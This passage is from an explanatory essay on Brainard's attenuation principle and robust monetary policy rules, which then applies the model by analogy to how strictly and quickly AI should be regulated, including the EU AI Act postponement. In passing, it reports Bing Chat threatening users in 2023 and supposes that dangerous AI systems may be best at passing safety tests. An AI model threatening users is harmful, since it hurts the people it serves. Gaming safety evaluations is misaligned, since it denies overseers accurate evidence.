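Here L(x) is the loss from setting the instrument at x, m₀ is the benchmark model, m is the distorted model, and E_m is the average if m is true. D is the *relative entropy* between m and m₀, which is the average of log(m/m₀) if m is true. It is zero when the models agree and larger when they are easier to tell apart with data.

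The *penalty parameter*, κ, is the penalty on the opponent for each unit of distance from the benchmark. When κ is very large, the opponent stays at the benchmark, and the policymaker minimises the expected loss under it. A smaller κ represents less trust in the benchmark, because the opponent can choose models further away from it. Hansen and Sargent also describe a version that sets a maximum distance instead of a penalty.

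Economic theory doesn't determine κ or the benchmark. Barlevy suggests making the choice of κ less arbitrary by setting it so that the opponent never picks a model that past data would clearly reject.

### Why early robust rules were aggressive

Economists who first applied these methods to interest rates mostly found that a central bank unsure of its model should respond more strongly. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, used a small model of the US economy in which households and firms look ahead. The central bank wants to limit variation in inflation, output and the interest rate. It doesn't know how strongly spending responds to interest rates, or prices to output, so it considers every value within the 95% confidence interval for each. Values within those ranges carry no penalty for being far from the estimates, and the bank chooses the rule with the smallest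 worst-case loss.

The bank follows a *Taylor rule*, which sets the interest rate by multiplying inflation and the output gap by fixed coefficients. With the output coefficient held at 0.5, the best inflation coefficient rises from 2.2 without uncertainty to 8.3 with it. If the benchmark is right, the robust rule increases the loss by 8%, from 2.28 to 2.46. In the worst case, it reduces the loss by about 8%, from 3.30 to 3.02.

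The worst case for Giannoni's bank is an economy in which shocks have large effects on inflation and output. The bank could offset them completely by moving its rate far enough, but it holds back because it dislikes volatile rates, not because it is uncertain. To guard against the worst case, it gives up some of this restraint and moves closer to the full offset, though never beyond it. The inflation coefficient rises only if the response to the output gap is strong enough and shocks fade fairly quickly. When shocks are very persistent, the best inflation coefficient becomes negative, and the rule may not lead to a single predictable path for the economy.

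Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, used a different model of the US economy, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values and not on expectations. They varied what the opponent could distort:

| What the opponent can distort | Inflation coefficient | Output coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| The model and the shocks together | 6.42 | 2.75 |
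| Every relationship in the model, with errors that change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Only the links between output, inflation and interest rates, with errors that change over time | 3.0 | 1.73 |

The last two rows show the rules that keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors, which is not quite the same as minimizing the worst-case loss. When the errors are permanent instead of changing, robustness produces a weaker response to inflation, with the coefficient falling below its benchmark value and towards 1. Onatski and Stock also proved, in a simplified model, that the ordinary optimal rules are already as robust as any rule can be when only the effect of output on inflation is uncertain.

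One explanation for the aggressive cases is that the worst case for a central bank is an unstable economy in which its policy has almost no effect. Only a very strong response can then keep inflation under control. If the benchmark model is right, the same response makes the economy more volatile than necessary.

The largest coefficients come from the formulation that Onatski and Stock consider less suitable, because it mixes errors in the model with unlucky shocks. In the formulation they prefer, which allows for changing errors in every relationship, the response to inflation is only about a fifth stronger than the benchmark. In Fed research using an estimated forward-looking model, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against one-time parameter shifts or uncertainty of an unspecified kind called for more aggressive rules, but guarding against errors in the model's dynamics called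 for less aggressive ones.

A central bank can respond more strongly in total while changing the interest rate more gradually. Pearlman (2019) describes a policymaker who weights several models by how well they forecast, rather than guarding against an imagined opponent. The best rule across the models was more aggressive than the best rule for any single model, but it also tied the interest rate more closely to its previous level.

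### Robustness in Brainard's own problem

Barlevy argues that the aggressive results come from the models, not from robustness. He considers a central bank that must choose a fixed response to shocks of uncertain persistence. A robust bank, which guards against the worst case, responds more strongly than it would if it knew the persistence. But so does a bank that gives equal weight to equal errors on either side and minimises its average loss, because persistent misses do more damage than brief ones.

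When Barlevy applies minimax to Brainard's problem, the result depends on the range of multipliers the policymaker considers. Suppose the bank in the running example knows only that its multiplier is between 0.25 and 0.75. For any cut x, the largest loss occurs at one end of the range:

- if policy is weak, the loss is (2 − 0.25x)²
- if policy is strong, the loss is (2 − 0.75x)²

Raising the cut, x, reduces the loss when policy is weak and eventually increases the loss when policy is strong, so the bank minimises the larger of the two by making them equal. Both losses are 1 at x = 4, which is also the certainty-equivalent response, so there is no attenuation. Brainard's cut of 3.2 points has a lower average loss if the two ends are equally likely. But its loss is 1.44 when policy is weak, so it is worse under minimax, which compares only the largest loss from each cut.

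In general, the minimax cut is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.7, the bank should cut by 5 points, more than the certainty-equivalent response to its best estimate of 0.5. If it runs from 0.25 to 1, the bank should cut by 3.2 points, which is the same cut that Brainard's formula gives, but for a different reason.

If the multiplier might be negative, the minimax response is zero, as it was for estimated effects with several targets. Doing nothing guarantees a loss of 4. Either a rate cut or a rate rise could lower inflation, so any move has a worst-case loss above 4.

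The switch from a large cut to none is abrupt. If the multiplier ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the bank should cut by 4 points, for a worst-case loss of 3.84. If it ranges from −0.01 to 1.01, the same cut has a worst-case loss of 4.16, and the bank should do nothing. Doing nothing lowers the worst-case loss by 0.16, but it gives up a policy that would hit the target exactly if the multiplier were 0.5. Barlevy says that robust control has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in situations like this.

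The economist Lars Svensson objects more generally that very unlikely models can determine the robust policy. Barlevy replies that a policymaker who has no probabilities can't call the worst case unlikely, and that whether to guard against it is a matter of taste. Christopher Sims, another critic, would still calculate the robust policy, to ask what beliefs would justify it and whether they are reasonable. For example, when the multiplier ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, a cut of 4 points minimises the average loss if the weak multiplier has a probability of 75%. A bank that finds that probability too pessimistic has a reason to cut by less.

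Hansen and Sargent's penalty method supported aggressive rules in other models, but in Brainard's problem it leads to more attenuation than Brainard recommended. The benchmark here is a normal distribution for the multiplier with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, with no other disturbances. With an infinite penalty, the best cut is Brainard's 3.2 points. It falls to about 3.1 when the penalty, κ, is 4, 2.8 when κ is 2 and 1.8 when κ is 1. The opponent does its damage through the bank's own instrument, so a bank that trusts its model less should use the instrument less.

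### Forceful action after 2021

The ECB has moved away from the tiny steps that Draghi defended in 2019. Its 2021 strategy promised forceful action mainly when inflation was too low, and RTÉ reports that some central bankers now regard that emphasis as a mistake. Prices then surged in 2021 and 2022 and caught the ECB unprepared, as the Khaleej Times (2025) reported.

In its June 2025 strategy, the ECB recognises the importance of "appropriately forceful or persistent monetary policy action" when inflation stays far from 2% in either direction. It says the aim is to stop such deviations from becoming entrenched through people's expectations. Dupraz and colleagues also worry about expectations, but the ECB's reason applies even to a central bank that knows its multiplier exactly.

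The ECB reports that most measures of longer-term expectations stayed at 2% during the surge. It suggests that its new target, backed by forceful tightening, helped keep them there. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how expectations would have changed if the ECB had raised rates more slowly.

The new wording is also consistent with Brainard. His response is proportional to the gap, so a bank that always moves its rate 20% less than the certainty-equivalent response will still raise it four times as much when the gap is four times as large.

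## Does the principle support regulating AI gradually?

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face both of the uncertainties in Brainard's model. They don't know how much harm AI will do or how much of that harm their rules will prevent. No published work appears to apply the model to AI regulation, so the comparison is only an analogy.

### Translating the model

The instrument is the strictness of a rule, such as how much testing a company must do before releasing an AI system. The multiplier is how much harm each unit of strictness removes. The gap is how far expected harm exceeds what society would tolerate for the sake of AI's benefits.

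In the running example, expected harm is 2 units too high. The certainty-equivalent strictness is 4, and Brainard's formula lowers it to 3.2.

A regulator can overshoot by blocking useful AI along with harmful AI. The tolerated level of harm is the point below which further reductions sacrifice more than they gain, so ending up below it is also a loss.

Doubt about whether a rule works is multiplier uncertainty. Companies might meet a testing requirement only on paper, or the tests might miss the dangerous behaviour. This doubt favours a milder rule. It also favours a mix of measures that are unlikely to fail together, such as testing, incident reporting and liability, just as a central bank can gain from buying bonds as well as cutting its rate. It doesn't favour introducing the rule more slowly, because strictness and speed are separate choices. A regulator can impose a strictness of 3.2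 all at once or phase in a strictness of 4 over several years.

Doubt about how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favour a milder rule. The best strictness is 3.2 whether the excess harm is certain to be 2 or equally likely to be 0 or 4. Someone who wants light rules because of this doubt has to argue that the expected harm is low, not just uncertain.

This assumes that the rule's effect is independent of the danger. Vansteenberghe includes this condition when stating Brainard's result, but it may well not hold for AI. A rule that stops a fixed share of dangerous systems prevents more harm when there is more harm to prevent. Suppose the excess harm is either 1 or 3, and the multiplier is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A strictness of 4 then removes exactly the excess harm in both cases, so the regulator shouldn't hold back. But the most dangerous systems might also be the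 best at passing safety tests. If the multiplier is 0.75 when the excess harm is 1 and 0.25 when it is 3, the best strictness falls to 2.4.

Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Vansteenberghe quotes Rudebusch as saying that when several parameters are uncertain, "almost nothing can be said even qualitatively" about how the best rule changes.

The argument also applies to the companies that deploy AI. If a developer wants to produce 2 units of benefit, and each unit of deployment adds 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, it should deploy 3.2 units instead of the 4 it would deploy if the effect were certain. The principle therefore supports restraint by anyone using an instrument with uncertain effects. A light rule limits the uncertainty from regulation, but it may increase the uncertainty from deployment.

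### When too little regulation costs more than too much

Under quadratic loss, overshooting a target is as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. That is a reasonable approximation for inflation a little above or below 2%. But many people who worry about AI think too little regulation would do far more damage than too much, while others think the opposite.

Suppose the multiplier is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, and too little regulation costs w times as much as too much. For any strictness between 2.67 and 8, the rule does too little if the multiplier is low and too much if it is high. The average loss is

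½·w(2 − 0.25x)² + ½(2 − 0.75x)²

and the best strictness is

x = (0.5w + 1.5) / (0.0625w + 0.5625)

| Cost of too little regulation relative to too much (w) | Best strictness |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 5.47 |

If regulating too little is as bad as regulating too much by the same amount, the best strictness is 3.2, as Brainard's rule gives. If regulating too little is five times as bad, the best strictness is above the certainty-equivalent response of 4. It is exactly 4 when regulating too little is three times as bad, because at that strictness the rule misses by one unit in either case, and making it slightly stricter increases the overshoot three times as fast as it reduces the undershoot.

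Uncertainty about the danger also affects the best strictness when too little and too much regulation are not equally bad. Suppose the regulator knows that the multiplier is 0.5, but the excess harm is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best strictness is 4. If too little regulation is five times as bad as too much, the best strictness rises to 5.33, because the regulator has more reason to guard against the higher level of harm. A regulator who thinks too much regulation is the worse mistake would choose a strictness below 4.

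### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Brainard's one-period formula also leaves out whether the regulator can correct a mistake. Suppose a regulator imposes a rule, learns the true multiplier after a year, and then adjusts the rule for a second year. With equal costs, it should start at 3.2 if it can revise the rule freely and at 2.95 if it can only tighten it. If it can only loosen the rule, perhaps because businesses have come to depend on AI, it should start at 3.64.

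A mistake that lasts longer counts for more, exactly as if it were more harmful. If a rule that is too weak would stay in force for three years, but the regulator could correct one that is too strict after one year, the best starting point is 4. The same reasoning applies to harm that continues after its cause is gone. If regulators can never repeal a rule, that is a reason to start with a milder one, but not to go without a rule. In this example, the best starting point never falls below 2.67, the right strictness if the rule turns out to be strong.

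Waiting is a poor way to resolve this kind of uncertainty, because a regulator with no rule in force may learn how dangerous AI is but learns little about how well its rules work. In the example, a regulator that waits a year has a loss of 4 in the first year and 0.80 in the second. One that starts at 3.2 and can revise freely has a loss of 0.80 in the first year and none in the second.

The gap may also grow in the meantime. If the excess harm rises from 2 to 3, the response under Brainard's rule rises from 3.2 to 4.8. *Radical Optionality* describes a "pacing problem", in which technology often changes too fast for the law to keep up. A regulator whose rules take years to pass should therefore design them for the gap it expects when they take effect.

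Companies' responses can change the multiplier as well. In a model of low-quality AI content, *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) shows that a lasting tax on this content reduces the return on finding cheaper ways to make it, so any fixed tax rate becomes wrong over time.

If a weak rule does harm and a strong one does good, moving partway towards the strong rule can be worse than either adopting it in full or doing nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models safety thresholds for two players, one who builds an AI system and one who fine-tunes it, and finds that weak regulation can backfire. Brainard's model doesn't allow for this, because in it half as much regulation has half the effect.

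### Economic models of AI adoption

Most economic models of AI under uncertainty are about how quickly society should adopt AI, not how strict a rule should be when its effects are uncertain. Their conclusions depend heavily on how people learn about AI's harms.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Society learns just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

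In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster, taking about 40 years to reach every sector. If the technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

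This caution comes from the value of learning before making a choice that may be permanent. It doesn't come from a dislike of variable outcomes, as in Brainard's model, because their planner is risk-neutral.

Companies adopt AI too quickly in this model because they ignore some of the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector can correct this, as long as regulators know enough about the damage in that sector. In their numerical example, each sector's tax starts high and falls as years pass without a disaster. They also suggest barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Gradual adoption therefore calls for rules that start strict and loosen over time, the reverse of phasing in regulation.

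*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 28% chance of being dangerous and also doing 4 units of harm per period. Its expected value is −0.12 per period, so a planner who could not learn whether it was dangerous would reject it.

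If adoption is reversible, the planner should instead adopt AI fully for one period, which reveals whether it is dangerous. The planner loses 0.12 in expectation in that period but has a 72% chance of gaining 1 in the next, so the expected total is 0.60 without discounting. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption loses 0.24 over the two periods, and the planner does best by starting at about 43% adoption. The chance to learn can also slow adoption. If the chance of danger is 20% and adoption is irreversible, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt fully, but one who can learn should start at two thirds adoption.

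The type of harm probably determines whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth. Laboratory tests can show that a model gives dangerous instructions, but they can't easily show how years of using it will affect students. Gans's case for fast adoption is strongest for harms that appear quickly and that society can reverse. It is weak for a rare disaster, which might not happen during the trial period.

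*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) comes closest to Brainard's mathematics. A developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm, and greater novelty makes its side effects harder to predict. Harm is the square of the side effect, so expected harm rises with the side effect's variance. In the version without testing, the developer makes the algorithm too novel because it counts only the harm to itself. A cap on novelty is enough to correct this.

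In a second version, the developer can first test the algorithm on a small group of users. Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring regulatory approval is then not enough, because developers still create algorithms that are too risky. Making them pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem, but a company can't pay more than it has. When testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with limited liability comes close to the best outcome. This result assumes that a test on a tiny group reveals the algorithm's side effects perfectly, but such a test would miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a system.

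None of these models provides much support for starting with mild rules and tightening them later. Gans offers the best case for it, but only where adoption is reversible or the planner would otherwise reject AI.

### How much evidence should regulators wait for?

The International Center for Law & Economics recommends "strategic forbearance" in its comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It wants regulators to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence, and to avoid detailed AI rules for now. Early rules may ban useful applications and miss harmful ones, and can stay in force long after they become obsolete. Waiting leaves regulators the option of writing better rules later.

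The first of these concerns is multiplier uncertainty, and the second is that rules are hard to repeal. Both justify a milder start, but in Brainard's model neither justifies having no rule. ICLE also proposes that AI rules expire unless lawmakers renew them, which would limit the harm from an early mistake and so weaken the case for waiting.

ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004, the US Congress temporarily barred most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred, and it later extended the ban several times. ICLE credits this approach with helping the industry grow. But passengers had to give informed consent, and the aviation regulator could still license launches and protect the public on the ground. Much of the concern about AI, by contrast, is about risks to people who never agreed to them.

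Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell prefers rules for specific uses, combined with insurance and other ways of compensating people who are harmed. In Brainard's terms, preventive rules have a multiplier near zero against unforeseen harms, so regulators need a different instrument. Compensation is sensible for losses that a company or its insurer can pay, but it works badly for harm that money can't repair or that would bankrupt the company responsible.

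*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A good record does not prove safety either, as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

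Casper and colleagues therefore want early regulation to focus on producing evidence. Brainard's formula takes the uncertainty about the multiplier as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of a rule that reduces that uncertainty. If reporting requirements halved the standard deviation in the running example to 0.125, the best strictness would rise from 3.2 to about 3.8, and the expected loss would fall from 0.80 to about 0.24. Reporting requirements also tend to be easier to reverse than a ban.

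ICLE also wants evidence, and favours pilot programmes and conditional approvals. It disagrees with Casper and colleagues mainly about whether companies will reveal enough without new legal duties. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that could lead to stricter rules.

### The EU's postponement

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties set to take effect in stages. Those for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before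 the first of these duties would have applied.

The regulation's reasons were mainly about readiness. Technical standards that would have shown companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance, and these delays had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gave the same reasons and would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. It did not argue that the duties might fail to reduce harm. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no meaningful policy options to compare.

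Without standards, companies would have to guess what a rule required, which could also make its effects less predictable. Brainard's principle would then support milder duties on the original date, but the EU mostly kept the duties and postponed them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy time.

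The same EU regulation that postponed some AI rules also bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the postponement for a broad pause in AI regulation.

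Postponing rules has drawbacks even when the reasons for it are good. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) report in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* that the evidence on how EU technology rules affect innovation is mixed, but that uncertainty about future rules more consistently discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. The EU says that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can guide the rest, but it will not have comparable experience of how well the high-risk duties work until at least December 2027.
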